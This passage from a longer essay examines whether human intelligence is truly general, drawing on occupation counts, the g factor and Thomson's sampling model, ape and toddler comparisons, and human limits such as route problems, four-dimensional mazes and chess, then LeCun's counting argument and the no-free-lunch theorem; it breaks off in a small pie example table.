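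The list's growth doesn't show how far human ability extends beyond what humans evolved to do, because only tasks that humans can do are added. The 40 new tasks came from 980 that humans hadn't evolved to do, and they were added because humans turned out to be capable of them. To find out how often humans fail, researchers would need a record of work that people wanted done, tried to learn and gave up on, which labour statistics don't include.

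Some of these failures are hidden inside jobs that do exist. Some modern fighter aircraft are so unstable that no pilot could fly one without a computer constantly making small corrections. Flying fighters appears on the list of occupations as a human success, but pilots can fly these aircraft only because engineers automated the part that humans couldn't do.

New jobs may also need few new abilities, just as a rocket engineer may be using abilities that evolved for making spears. The tarot editor was looking for hands that looked wrong, and people have always looked at hands. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study of freelance work with Upwork, finds clients asking for new combinations of skills. Combining old skills in new ways still takes some breadth.

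### What one person can do

The circularity guarantees only that humans as a species can do every job on the list, not that any one person can. Someone who learnt a new occupation every two years from the age of 18 to 68 would learn 25, or about 3% of the 831 in the US wage data.

The claim that most newborns could grow up to do most of these jobs isn't circular, because a species can cover all its jobs without having flexible members. In a leafcutter ant colony, tiny workers tend the fungus they eat and much larger ones defend the nest, and neither can do the other's job because their bodies differ too much. Humans could have been similar, with some born able to do only plumbing and others only law. A few jobs do need unusual bodies or talents, such as singing bass in an opera or playing professional basketball, but most don't seem to. So the range of jobs is some evidence that individual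 humans are flexible, but only across the things humans do.

The share of its own species' jobs that an individual does is still a poor measure of breadth. A worker honeybee typically cleans cells, feeds larvae, builds comb and then forages within several weeks. She does a larger share of the jobs in her hive than any person does of the jobs in an economy, but she isn't broader than a person, because a hive has so few jobs.

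Counting jobs doesn't solve the problem, since the number depends on who divides them up. The US wage data has 831 occupations, while Upwork sorts everything its freelancers do into 64 categories. To say how much more varied human work is than a bee's, we would need a way to compare tasks that didn't depend on how either species divides up its work.

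## What do tests of people and other animals show about breadth?

Psychologists who test intelligence write their own tasks, so they aren't limited to work that employers will pay for, and they can give the same task to a toddler and a chimpanzee. Their best-known finding about people is the g factor, which many of them call general intelligence. If g measured breadth, psychologists would already know whether humans are generally intelligent.

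### What the g factor describes

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared children's results in several school subjects and in a test of musical pitch. The table gives some of the correlations he found. A correlation of 1 means two sets of results rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | Classics | English | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.78 | | |
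| Maths | 0.70 | 0.64 | |
| Telling pitches apart | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

All the correlations are positive. Children who did well in classics also tended to do well in maths and to be better than average at telling musical notes apart. Later psychologists found the same pattern in many other sets of tests and many other populations.

Spearman thought that each result depended on one general ability, g, and on a second ability that mattered only for that subject. A subject's loading is its correlation with g. In his data the loadings are 0.96 for classics, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for maths and 0.67 for pitch. If g is all that two subjects have in common, their correlation should be the product of their loadings. For classics and English that gives

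0.96 × 0.80 = 0.77

and the real figure is 0.78. For maths and pitch the product is 0.50 and the real figure is 0.45. Larger sets of tests fit less well, so psychologists now add narrower factors, such as verbal and spatial ability, beneath g. Even so, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the share of the variation in people's scores that a single component typically accounts for at 40–60%, and notes that g is a strong predictor of success at school and at work.

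But g describes how people differ, and a person's breadth doesn't depend on those differences. Suppose a school teaches all its pupils to swim equally well. Each pupil can now do one more thing, but the correlations between their other results stay the same, and so does g. If all humans had the same abilities, there would be no g factor because there would be no differences to correlate, yet each of us could still learn everything we can learn now.

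In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi applies the same statistical method to ten attributes of different car models. The leading factor goes up with price, weight, engine size and number of passengers, and down with fuel economy. It therefore describes whether a car is bigger or smaller than average, not how many kinds of job it can do.

### Thomson's model

The g factor could still be indirect evidence of breadth, if people's scores correlate because each person has one ability that she uses for everything. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, most psychologists' models treat g as a cause of test scores, not a consequence. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) compare g as a cause to temperature, which causes the readings on a set of thermometers, and g as a consequence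 to an economic index, which only summarizes the figures that go into it. They add that a single factor in people's scores doesn't imply a single general module in the brain.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson had shown by 1916 how the correlations could arise without any general ability. Suppose a mind has 100 small abilities, and being good at one of them makes a person no more likely to be good at any other. One test draws on 80 of them, picked at random, and another test draws on 20. On average the two tests will have 16 abilities in common, because the first test uses 80% of everything, including 80% of the 20. If all the abilities count equally, the expected correlation is

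16 / √(80 × 20) = 16 / 40 = 0.4

In general, two tests that use fractions p and q of the abilities should correlate at √p × √q. This is Spearman's multiplication rule again, with the square root of each test's fraction in place of its loading. A table of correlations that fits the rule therefore can't show which of the two men was right.

Shalizi tried a version of this on a computer with 11 tests, the number in an earlier version of a widely used IQ test. Each simulated test drew on a random selection from a pool of 500 abilities, plus some that no other test used, for a total of 2,766 independent abilities. Only three of these affected every test. Yet across 1,000 simulated people, a single factor described 48% of the variation in scores, and the results passed a standard check for having just one factor. That percentage was unusually high, but the average over 1,000 repetitions, 29%, was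 still close to the figure of about a third that Shalizi gives as usual for real intelligence tests.

Thomson's critics think his theory still relies on g. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that if each small ability can contribute to any test, the whole collection is just general ability divided into parts. That seems partly right. If half of Thomson's abilities helped only with words and the other half only with shapes, verbal and spatial tests would share no abilities and wouldn't correlate. But a thousand independent abilities, each useful in many tests, are still not one ability, and a person could be strong in some and weak in others. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised other objections, including that brain damage sometimes has very specific effects and that some very narrow tests have high loadings on g. Van der Maas and colleagues are not sure how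 robust these findings are.

They prefer a third explanation, mutualism, in which abilities strengthen one another as they develop. A bigger vocabulary makes it easier for a child to reason, and reasoning well helps the child learn words faster. In their model each ability has its own ceiling, unrelated to the others, but the final scores still correlate because the abilities strengthen one another. If every ability strengthens every other equally, the model gives exactly the same correlations as a single g with equal loadings. *Measuring mental capacity* reports that Thomson's and Spearman's models are also statistically indistinguishable, even though they imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

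Psychologists care a good deal about which of these models is correct, but the answer matters less for breadth. Someone with a thousand small abilities that combine in different ways could learn as many kinds of things as someone who uses a single ability for everything.

### Tasks that never get into a test

The makers of intelligence tests want to tell people apart. A question that everyone gets right or everyone gets wrong adds the same amount to every score, so they drop it. If they try out 100 questions, of which everyone can answer 30 and nobody can answer 20, they keep the other 50. The finished test therefore contains no question that is beyond all humans, however many such questions they tried.

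*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) makes this point about the hard questions, but dropping the easy ones matters too. Nearly every adult can recognise a friend's face, follow a simple story and cross a crowded room without bumping into anyone. These abilities must make up a large part of human breadth, yet they hardly affect g because people barely differ in them. Intelligence tests therefore leave out abilities that all humans share, as well as those that no human has.

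Test makers also have reason to drop questions that don't correlate with the rest. *g versus c* reports that published IQ test results often contain low, zero or even negative correlations between items, and suggests that these "rotten apples" may need removing from later versions. Removing them makes g look stronger. In one of Shalizi's simulations, of five variables with random positive correlations, a single factor described 56% of the variation. Dropping the variable that fitted worst raised the figure to 68%, although the correlations had no real cause. Shalizi also complains that psychologists validate new tests by checking that they correlate with old ones, so a task that requires plenty of intelligence but doesn't correlate with the old tests could never qualify.

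The tests are still useful for comparing people, but they work less well on anything else. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) describe a very small computer program, written in 2003, that scored fairly well on many IQ tests and could do nothing else of interest. People who score well on a number puzzle can usually do many other things too, but solving the puzzle doesn't require those other abilities.

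Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. If we tested people at sprinting, running marathons, swimming, sit-ups and throwing a basketball, their results would probably correlate, and we could extract a physical g factor. That wouldn't mean a very fit person could handle any physical task, since human bodies can't survive unaided on Venus, in Jupiter's atmosphere or in most of the Earth's oceans. He is also struck that an animal that evolved to run on the savannah can climb Everest and skydive. He thinks minds are likewise surprisingly adaptable but still highly specialised.

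The comparison shows that a g factor doesn't imply breadth, because physical ability has a g factor and plainly has limits. It is weaker as an argument that human minds are specialised. Chollet says human bodies are unfit for nearly all of the universe "by volume", but most of that volume is empty space, where there is very little to do. Weighting physical tasks by volume is no more neutral than weighting mental tasks by wages. Even if human bodies are specialised, showing that human minds are too would require finding things they can't do.

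### Apes and toddlers

Testing two species on the same tasks avoids part of this problem, since a task that one species can't do may be easy for the other. The largest such comparison of its time was *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007), which gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia. The children could talk but were years away from starting school.

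Ten of the tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of hidden food or judging which of two amounts was larger. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze. Herrmann and colleagues reasoned that if humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should be ahead by about the same amount in both. If humans are instead specialised for learning from one another, the children should be ahead only on the social tasks. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct responses:

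| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking a reward after a hidden move | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Tracking a reward when its location changes | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Judging amounts after an addition | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Solving a problem after watching a solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
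| Following someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |

The children and the chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did much better on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that other human abilities develop from these skills.

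But the averages depend heavily on two tasks. The stick task was a single trial, and most of the children failed it. Without it, the averages for the physical tasks would be about 73% for children and 67% for chimpanzees. Without the task of learning from a demonstration, the children's lead on the social tasks would shrink from 38 points to about 20. The pattern remains but is less stark. Guessing also distorts the comparison between physical and social tasks, because lucky guesses narrow the measured gap between good and bad performers, and a guess could be right in nine of the ten physical tasks but in only a third of the social ones.

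The children also did better than the chimpanzees on the three tasks that involved causes but no active use of a tool. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that what sets humans apart may therefore be an understanding of hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. Seed and Tomasello (2010) likewise find more controversy over whether primates understand causes than over how well they understand objects and space. If an understanding of hidden causes does set humans apart, their advantage extends beyond social skills, but still not to all of cognition.

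Primatologists also questioned whether the test was fair. In *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, de Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008) point out that the children had a parent beside them, heard spoken instructions and dealt with a member of their own species, while the apes were alone, got no spoken instructions and had to read the behaviour of a human. Apes do learn from other apes, and groups of wild chimpanzees have their own traditions.

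Herrmann and colleagues reply that most of these differences would have affected the physical tasks just as much, so they can't explain why the apes did badly only on the social ones. The experimenter's species could explain it, but one earlier study compared human and ape demonstrators and found no difference. The children were also shyer with the experimenters than the apes were. In answer to similar criticisms, Tomasello and Call (2008) add that there is no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and some evidence that they have more, especially if humans raised them.

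This is a good reply to the charge that the apes were ill at ease, but it also qualifies the most lopsided result, 86% against 10%. Herrmann and colleagues explain that they never meant that apes can't learn by watching. Children more often copy exactly what a demonstrator does, while apes often prefer to solve the problem in their own way, so part of that gap comes from what children and apes choose to do. Tomasello (2018) recalls that his group first concluded that children imitate actions and chimpanzees only reproduce results, and that later research forced them to soften this.

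Dogs are another reason to doubt the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, and humans have bred dogs to live with them. If that breeding raised dogs' social scores, the scores may partly measure how well an animal gets on with people.

Even if the tie on the physical tasks is accurate, it doesn't mean that chimpanzees are as broad as humans. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and a ten-year-old child can usually read, do long division and explain the rules of football. The study suggests that this huge difference grows from a rather uneven advantage at age two, which fits the view that culture accounts for much of what humans achieve.

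### A chimpanzee's memory for numbers

In at least one well-known experiment, a chimpanzee did better than human adults. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University reported on a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, who had learnt the order of the numerals from 1 to 9. Five numerals appeared at scattered points on a touchscreen, and then white squares covered them. The player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and a group of university students both got about 80% of the trials right. At 210 milliseconds, too little time to look around the screen, the students fell to about 40% and Ayumu stayed near 80%.

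This doesn't show that chimpanzees have better memories than people, though newspapers took it that way. Ayumu had practised a great deal and the students very little. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns let two people practise the task at length, and they became as accurate as Ayumu. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson got a similar result in 2010. Ayumu's score wasn't typical of chimpanzees either. His mother, Ai, had worked with numerals for far longer than he had, but she got worse as the display got shorter, as the students did.

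If it is unfair to compare a practised chimpanzee with an unpractised student, the comparison of apes and toddlers is unfair too, this time to the apes. By the age of two and a half, a child has watched adults point at things and show her how to do things nearly every day of her life. The sanctuary apes also had human carers, but probably had far fewer such lessons.

### General ability in other species

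Animals have g factors as well. Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence in 2017 and argued that general intelligence isn't unique to humans. In one of the best-known experiments, Louis Matzel and colleagues put 56 mice through five learning tasks and found that a single factor accounted for 38% of the variation. Burkart and colleagues also pointed to studies of primates in which species that did well in one kind of task tended to do well in others.

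Critics objected that a mouse that is hungrier or less frightened than the others may do better at every task with a food reward without being any cleverer. Herrmann and colleagues found something similar in their apes, where the bolder ones did better on the physical tasks. The correlations may also be weaker than the early studies suggested. When Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues pooled 555 correlations from animal studies in 2020, the average was only about 0.19. Thomson's argument also applies equally to mice and schoolchildren.

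Mice might have a g factor. It would account for a share of the variation among Matzel's mice close to what psychologists often find in people, yet nobody thinks that mice can learn nearly as many kinds of things as people can. So a species can have a strong g factor and still be narrow.

### Making the comparison fair

A test can also underrate an animal because the test suits human hands, eyes or interests. Elephants did badly when experimenters gave them sticks to reach food with. An elephant has to hold a stick in its trunk, which it also needs for smelling and feeling the food. In 2011 Preston Foerder and colleagues reported that Kandula, a young elephant in a Washington zoo, ignored the sticks but rolled a large cube under some fruit and stood on the cube to reach the fruit.

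Dowe and Hernández-Orallo propose a general rule for such cases. The task must stay the same for every subject, but the way it is presented and answered should change to suit each one, without giving away part of the solution or hiding part of the problem. Their example is Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome. Doctors thought she was in a vegetative state until they realised that she could spell out words by blinking. Before then, she would have scored zero on any ordinary test. The rule is hard to apply to animals, because we often don't know whether an animal has failed to understand a task or just doesn't care about it.

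In 2013, the philosopher Cameron Buckner gave the name anthropofabulation to the bias of judging animals against an inflated idea of human performance. Sceptics may say, for instance, that a chimpanzee doesn't really understand what another chimpanzee can see because it only responds to cues such as head direction, but people also rely on such cues all the time and rarely reason their way to a conclusion about what somebody else can see. Herrmann and colleagues' results help correct the inflated idea of humans, since the children followed an adult's gaze in fewer than half the trials and 77% of them couldn't get a reward with a stick. Someone who had seen only the apes' scores might well have guessed that any human would get nearly everything right.

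Correcting for all these biases would narrow many of the gaps between humans and other animals, and might reverse a few. It would also show that humans can't do everything other animals can. Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *Human ≠ AGI* that humans, dolphins, elephants and mice are each general over a different set of tasks, and that these sets overlap but none contains the others. For example, humans can learn chess, which no other animal can, but can't learn to communicate as many other animals do.

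But humans can have a wider range of abilities than other animals without doing better at everything. The biases in these experiments affect whether an ape scores 40% or 60% on a short task with a food reward. They can't plausibly explain why no ape has learnt to read a novel, keep accounts or play the violin, even though some have grown up in human homes with people who badly wanted them to learn. A better-designed test might show that apes understand far more than we thought about tools, numbers and one another, but humans would still be able to learn many more kinds of things.

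The comparative claim holds because humans are ahead in so many fields that only a very odd way of grouping tasks would put another species in front. For example, a critic could put dogs ahead of people by counting a million tasks of telling one scent from another. The experiments give much less support to the idea that humans lead because they are better at every kind of thinking. At the age of two, children are well ahead of chimpanzees in some kinds and level or behind in others.

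## Which tasks lie outside human ability?

When people do well at one task and badly at another that is no harder for a computer, the difference probably comes from how human minds work, and it may show what they are specialised for. Because every finite mind fails at something, a single failure, such as being unable to memorise a telephone directory in an afternoon, is weak evidence about the breadth of human ability.

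### Short routes and long ones

In the travelling salesman problem, a salesman has to visit a number of towns once each and return home by the shortest route. With 16 towns there are already about 650 billion possible round trips, and nobody knows a method that always finds the shortest one quickly when there are many towns.

People nevertheless do well at the travelling salesperson problem by eye. *Individual Differences in Optimization Problem Solving* (Chronicle, MacGregor and colleagues, 2008) used results from 81 people who did nine 30-point problems and 93 who did nine 40-point problems. Their routes averaged 5% longer than the shortest possible on the easiest third of the problems and 8% longer on the hardest third. *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems* (Dry, Lee and colleagues, 2006) tested problems with 10 to 120 points and found that the time people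 took grew roughly in line with the number of points. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem* (2025) proposes that people see the points as clusters, find a route through each cluster and then join the routes. When participants also marked the clusters they saw, their routes followed those clusters perfectly in 52% of trials.

Chollet uses this problem as evidence that human minds are specialised. He argues that people find short routes easily because the task resembles navigation, and that they do badly when the goal is the longest route. Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2006), in *Optimizing and “Pessimizing”*, compared the two goals in two experiments, the second with 15 randomly placed points. They reasoned that general spatial intelligence should serve people equally well for either goal. People were significantly better at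 finding short routes, and at finding long ones they did worse than a very simple rule of always going to the furthest unvisited point.

An example with four towns at the corners of a square with 10-kilometre sides suggests why. The shortest round trip follows the sides and covers 40 kilometres. The longest uses both diagonals, covers about 48 kilometres and crosses itself, and the simple rule produces it immediately. People looking for short routes rarely draw lines that cross, which helps because the shortest route on a flat map never crosses itself, but the same habit would hinder them if they were looking for a long route.

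Finding the longest route doesn't seem to be inherently harder than finding the shortest. *Finding Longest Geometric Tours* shows that if travellers have to keep to a grid of streets, a computer can find the longest route in time proportional to the number of points, which nobody knows how to do for the shortest. The participants drew straight lines, so this result doesn't quite cover their task, but it suggests that their difficulty came from them rather than from the problem. Still, anyone could learn the furthest-point rule in a minute, so the experiments are much better evidence of what comes naturally to people than of what they could learn.

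People also find worse routes when the rules for measuring distance change. Sajedinia, Pizlo and Hélie (2019), in *Investigating the role of the visual system*, gave 91 students 30 maps with 50 points each. On ordinary maps, the students' routes were 12.6% longer than the best possible. For 27 of the students, half the points were red and half blue, and a step between colours counted as twice its length. Their routes were 20.7% longer than the best possible under that rule. Another group saw the colours without the doubling rule, and their routes were 12.7% longer than the best, so the colours themselves weren't a distraction.

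A computer model of the visual system did nearly as well as people on the ordinary maps, with an error of 14.2%, but much worse with the penalty, at 34.5%. Sajedinia and colleagues infer that people have another, less efficient way to solve problems when looking isn't enough. How people do this seems to vary a lot. Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues (2026) found errors from 3% to 32% in a similar experiment, reported in *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes*. Several participants changed colour only twice, by visiting all the points of one colour before the other, while another averaged 22 changes.

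People can also do well when distance doesn't matter. In *Human Performance on Hard Non-Euclidean Graph Problems*, Carruthers, Masson and Stege (2012) gave 14 students drawings of dots joined by lines. The students had to choose as few dots as possible while making sure that every line had a chosen dot on at least one end. They chose roughly 4% to 10% more dots than necessary. So Chollet is right that eyesight gives people an advantage on some problems, but without that advantage they usually do worse rather than fail completely.

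### Memory and the fourth dimension

People can't hold much in mind while they work. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the limit at about seven items, and in 2001 Nelson Cowan argued that it is nearer four when people can't group or rehearse them. Chollet gives the example of multiplying two ten-digit numbers, which takes 100 single-digit multiplications and a lot of carrying by the school method. Almost nobody can do this without paper, although competitors at the Mental Calculation World Cup multiply eight-digit numbers without writing down any working.

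Practice can get round the limit on short-term memory without removing it. In 1980, Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported that a student went from repeating seven digits to repeating 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. He was a keen runner and had learnt to think of the digits as running times. When the experimenters switched to letters, he could repeat only about six.

Chollet says that people cope very well with puzzles in two dimensions, much less well in three, and effectively not at all in four. This limit is strange because it has little to do with the amount of information. A point in four-dimensional space has only one more coordinate than a point in a room, and a computer needs only a little extra arithmetic to handle it.

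*Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* reviews an experiment in which Tyson Aflalo and Michael Graziano trained five adults on a four-dimensional maze. The participants practised at home for 15 minutes to an hour a day over several weeks. The screen showed a flat projection of the maze, with colours from red to blue marking position along the fourth dimension. At the end of the maze, participants had to point back to the start. In the laboratory they improved quickly over about 20 trials, levelled off, and improved again after about 160. They also did better than simulated navigators that used only three-dimensional reasoning.

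Five people is a small sample, and pointing in the right direction falls far short of picturing a four-dimensional shape. But "effectively not at all" now looks too strong. People learn to find their way in four dimensions very slowly, and hardly anyone has tried.

### A scrambled optic nerve

Practice might never overcome some limits on human ability. In the AI Podcast interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun imagines cutting the optic nerve, which carries about a million fibres from one eye, and inserting a device that reconnects the fibres in a random but fixed order. Each point of the image would then always arrive at the same wrong place. LeCun is sure that nobody could learn to see as well as other people do, even with the device in place from infancy.

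The device loses no information. Someone with a list of the swaps could restore the picture exactly, and a learner whose every cell received every fibre could do just as well with the scrambled picture as with the normal one. Cells in the visual cortex, however, connect mostly to others nearby, which works because neighbouring points in the world usually belong to the same object. A cell can detect the edge of a table by comparing fibres from adjacent points. After the scrambling, it would be comparing a point on the table with points on the ceiling and a shoe, and it would have no access to the rest of the table's edge.

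Nobody has tried this on a person, but plenty of evidence shows that brains can adapt to other changes in their input. Mriganka Sur and colleagues at MIT operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eye grew into the pathway that normally carries sound. Cells in the auditory cortex came to respond to light, and many responded most strongly to lines at a particular angle, as cells in the visual cortex do. In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur reported that these ferrets treated light that reached only the rewired side as light rather than sound, though they saw less sharply with that side.

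People can get used to seeing the world upside down. The psychologist George Stratton wore an inverting lens for eight days in the 1890s and gradually stopped reaching in the wrong direction. Later volunteers in Innsbruck learnt to ride bicycles in inverting goggles, although researchers dispute whether the world ever looks the right way up again. Frogs do much worse. When Roger Sperry turned their eyes upside down in the 1940s, they struck downwards at flies that were above them and never learnt to correct their aim.

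Blind people can also learn to use images delivered through the skin. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues described a dentist's chair with 400 vibrating points in its back that reproduced the image from a camera. Blind volunteers who moved the camera themselves learnt to recognise objects such as a telephone and a cup.

None of this shows that anyone could adapt to LeCun's device, because in each case neighbouring points stayed next to each other. The goggles turn the whole picture over, the chair lays it out on the skin, and the ferrets' fibres reached their new destination in roughly their old order. The ferret results do count against a different claim, that the auditory cortex can process only sound. A device called The vOICe, which comes a little closer to scrambling, turns a camera image into a sweep of sound, with height as pitch and brightness as loudness. Some blind users learn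 to recognise objects with it. But it still follows an orderly rule, so things close together in the picture sound alike or come one after another.

If the optic nerve were scrambled, fibres from neighbouring points would still tend to fire together, and developing brains use this shared timing to refine their connections. But they mostly do so over short distances, and a random scramble would send most neighbours far apart, so LeCun's prediction seems likely to be right. However, the prediction is only about sight, and people who have never seen anything can still learn law, mathematics or the piano, so a mind can depend on specialised wiring for one of its senses without being narrow in what it can learn.

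### Chess

The gap between Magnus Carlsen and the chess programs that Goldfeder and colleagues compare him with is certainly wide. His highest rating, 2882, is the best any person has achieved, while the top programs have ratings of around 3,600 on lists of their own. If the two scales matched, which they do only roughly, Carlsen's expected score per game against such a program would be

1 / (1 + 10^(718/400)) = 0.016

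or between one and two points from a hundred games. The program doesn't need a special computer either. In 2009 one running on a mobile phone scored nine and a half out of ten in a tournament in Buenos Aires.

LeCun's explanation, quoted in The Decoder, is that people lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, looking two moves ahead for both players means considering 30⁴, or about 810,000, sequences. A grandmaster uses experience to choose a tiny fraction of them to consider.

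When Goldfeder and colleagues call Carlsen good only by human standards, they treat the ease of writing a better chess program as an objective standard. But this replaces a standard that suits people with one that suits computers. By the new standard, Carlsen would be mediocre at chess and brilliant at walking, because of Moravec's paradox, which they cite themselves: chess is easy for computers and walking is hard, while the opposite is true for people.

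Perfect play is a standard for chess that favours neither humans nor computers. Computers have worked out the correct result of every position with seven pieces or fewer, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves, far beyond what a grandmaster could work out. So humans fall short at chess by a standard that isn't based on any species' abilities. But this standard only identifies mistakes, and somebody still has to decide how many a good player may make.

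Hassabis accepts that Carlsen doesn't play chess perfectly, since Carlsen's memory and time are limited. Hassabis praises the invention of chess instead, which changes the task from playing to inventing. This is fair in a dispute about breadth, because someone who can play a little, teach the rules and write a program that beats her can do more kinds of things than the program can.

But chess developed gradually. It grew out of an Indian game of about the sixth century, and the queen got its present powers only in the late fifteenth century. Players kept the versions they enjoyed, and people enjoy games they can follow but can't exhaust. Some other kind of mind might love chess on a four-dimensional board with 4,096 squares, but that game would never have caught on among humans. The invention of chess is good evidence that humans can create games, but much weaker evidence about how many kinds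 of games they could understand.

### Whether tools count

Most of these limits disappear if people are allowed to use tools. With the right program, anyone can find a very long route, multiply ten-digit numbers, rotate a four-dimensional shape and beat Carlsen at chess.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that some tools are part of the mind. In their example, Inga remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. If Inga's memory is part of her mind, they say, Otto's notebook is part of his, because it does the same job. Critics such as Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that something can work closely with a mind without being part of it.

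We can judge breadth without settling that dispute, by looking at how much of the result depends on the person. If a ten-year-old and a grandmaster both copy their moves from the same program, both will beat Carlsen, so neither has shown any skill at chess. If they both get a pencil and paper and an unfamiliar opening to analyse, the grandmaster will do far better. Paper extends what she can do, whereas the program does the work for her. (How far an unlimited supply of paper could extend a mind is a separate matter.)

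The program, like the submarine, still counts as an achievement of the human species. A fair comparison would give other animals the same tools, but the tools would rarely help them. A pocket calculator, for example, does not help a chimpanzee keep accounts. The ability to learn to use so many different tools is part of human breadth, even when a particular tool performs most of the task.

### Failures that nobody has noticed

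People thought up the longest-route problem, the four-dimensional maze and the scrambled nerve, and they could describe each in a sentence or two, including what would count as success. A list of known human failures therefore contains only tasks that humans can understand but can't do, or can't do well. It leaves out any tasks too strange for us to think of.

In the AI Podcast interview, LeCun says that humans seem general to themselves because they are unaware of what they can't perceive. His example is a gas. We can know its pressure, volume and temperature, but these are a tiny part of the full description, which would include the position and momentum of every molecule. We experience the rest as heat. LeCun says there might be strong patterns in how the molecules move that we aren't wired to perceive.

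He gives no evidence that such patterns exist, and if no mind could use them, there would be no task for humans to fail at. But people have overlooked real abilities before. Nobody knew that bats make sounds too high for us to hear until G. W. Pierce and Donald Griffin pointed an ultrasonic detector at some bats in 1938, so before then nobody could have listed navigating by ultrasound as something humans can't do.

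The list can also make humans look narrower than they are, because few people have practised the tasks on it. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. In 2021 Liam Norman and colleagues reported that 12 blind and 14 sighted people made good progress in learning this over ten weeks of training.

Suppose a man writes down all the English words he doesn't know. He can include words he has seen and never looked up, but not words he has never come across, so we can't learn much about his vocabulary from the length of his list. To test him properly, we could pick words at random from a dictionary. To test human ability in the same way, we would need a list of tasks that didn't depend on what anybody had thought of.

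## Do mathematical arguments show that no mind can be general?

One way to make a list of tasks that doesn't depend on what people have thought of is to include every possible task of some kind. Two mathematical arguments use such a list, and both seem to show that no mind is general. LeCun's argument is about how many different tasks a brain has room for. The other uses the no-free-lunch theorem, which is about how well anything can learn.

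### LeCun's count

In the AI Podcast interview, LeCun also asks how many different things a visual system could learn to recognise. If each of the million fibres in one optic nerve is either on or off, the brain can receive 2^1,000,000 different patterns from it, or about 10^301,030. Recognising a cat means answering yes to some of these patterns and no to the rest. Mathematicians call a rule that gives a yes or no for every pattern a Boolean function.

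With two fibres there are four possible pictures. A rule can answer yes or no to each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rules. Three fibres allow eight pictures and 256 rules. A million fibres allow

2^(2^1,000,000)

rules. (The transcript of the interview has "two to the one million", but that is the number of pictures. The correct figure is far larger, which only helps LeCun.)

A brain can't follow more rules than it has possible states. Suppose it has 10^14 synapses, the connections between its cells, and that each stores 32 bits. That makes 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so the brain can represent at most

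2^(3.2 × 10^15)

rules. The exponent here has 16 digits, while the exponent in the total number of rules has 301,030. LeCun concludes that humans are "ridiculously specialized", and Goldfeder and colleagues repeat the point in writing when they say that people can represent only an "infinitesimal fraction" of the possible functions.

The arithmetic is right, and no plausible correction to the number of synapses would change the result. But the same result holds for any physical object. In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the matter and energy of the observable universe could hold about 10^90 bits, or about 10^120 if gravity can store information too. Even with the larger figure, a computer that used the whole universe could represent at most 2^(10^120) rules, also an infinitesimal fraction of the total.

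Even for smaller pictures, the number of possible rules grows quickly with size. A device that can store any rule needs one bit for each possible picture. A brain with 3.2 × 10^15 bits could store any rule about a 7 by 7 grid of black or white squares, but not every rule about an 8 by 8 grid. The computer that used the whole universe could store any rule for grids up to about 20 by 20.

So if being general means having room for a decent share of all these rules, nothing could ever be general. LeCun's count doesn't help to compare minds either, because it measures only memory. A brain's 3.2 × 10^15 bits come to 400 terabytes, and a cupboard full of hard disks can hold more than that, so the cupboard would count as broader than any human. An elephant probably would too, since its brain is about three times as heavy as ours.

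### The no-free-lunch theorem

LeCun's argument depends on brains having limited memory, but the no-free-lunch theorem would apply even to a mind with unlimited memory. The computer scientist David Wolpert and others proved several versions of it in the 1990s. Wolpert (2020) writes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that all methods of learning or search perform equally well if every possible problem counts equally. Only performance on new cases matters here, since anyone can get old ones right by remembering the answers.

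A small example shows why the theorem is true. Suppose a bakery sells three kinds of pie, and each kind either contains nuts or doesn't, so there are eight possibilities. A customer has tried the first two and has to guess about the third. The table shows when she would be right if she always guessed that the third was like the second, along with two ways of weighting the possibilities.

| Pie 1 | Pie 2 | Pie 3 | Guess "same as pie 2" | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
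|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuts | nuts | nuts | right | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| nuts | nuts | none | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
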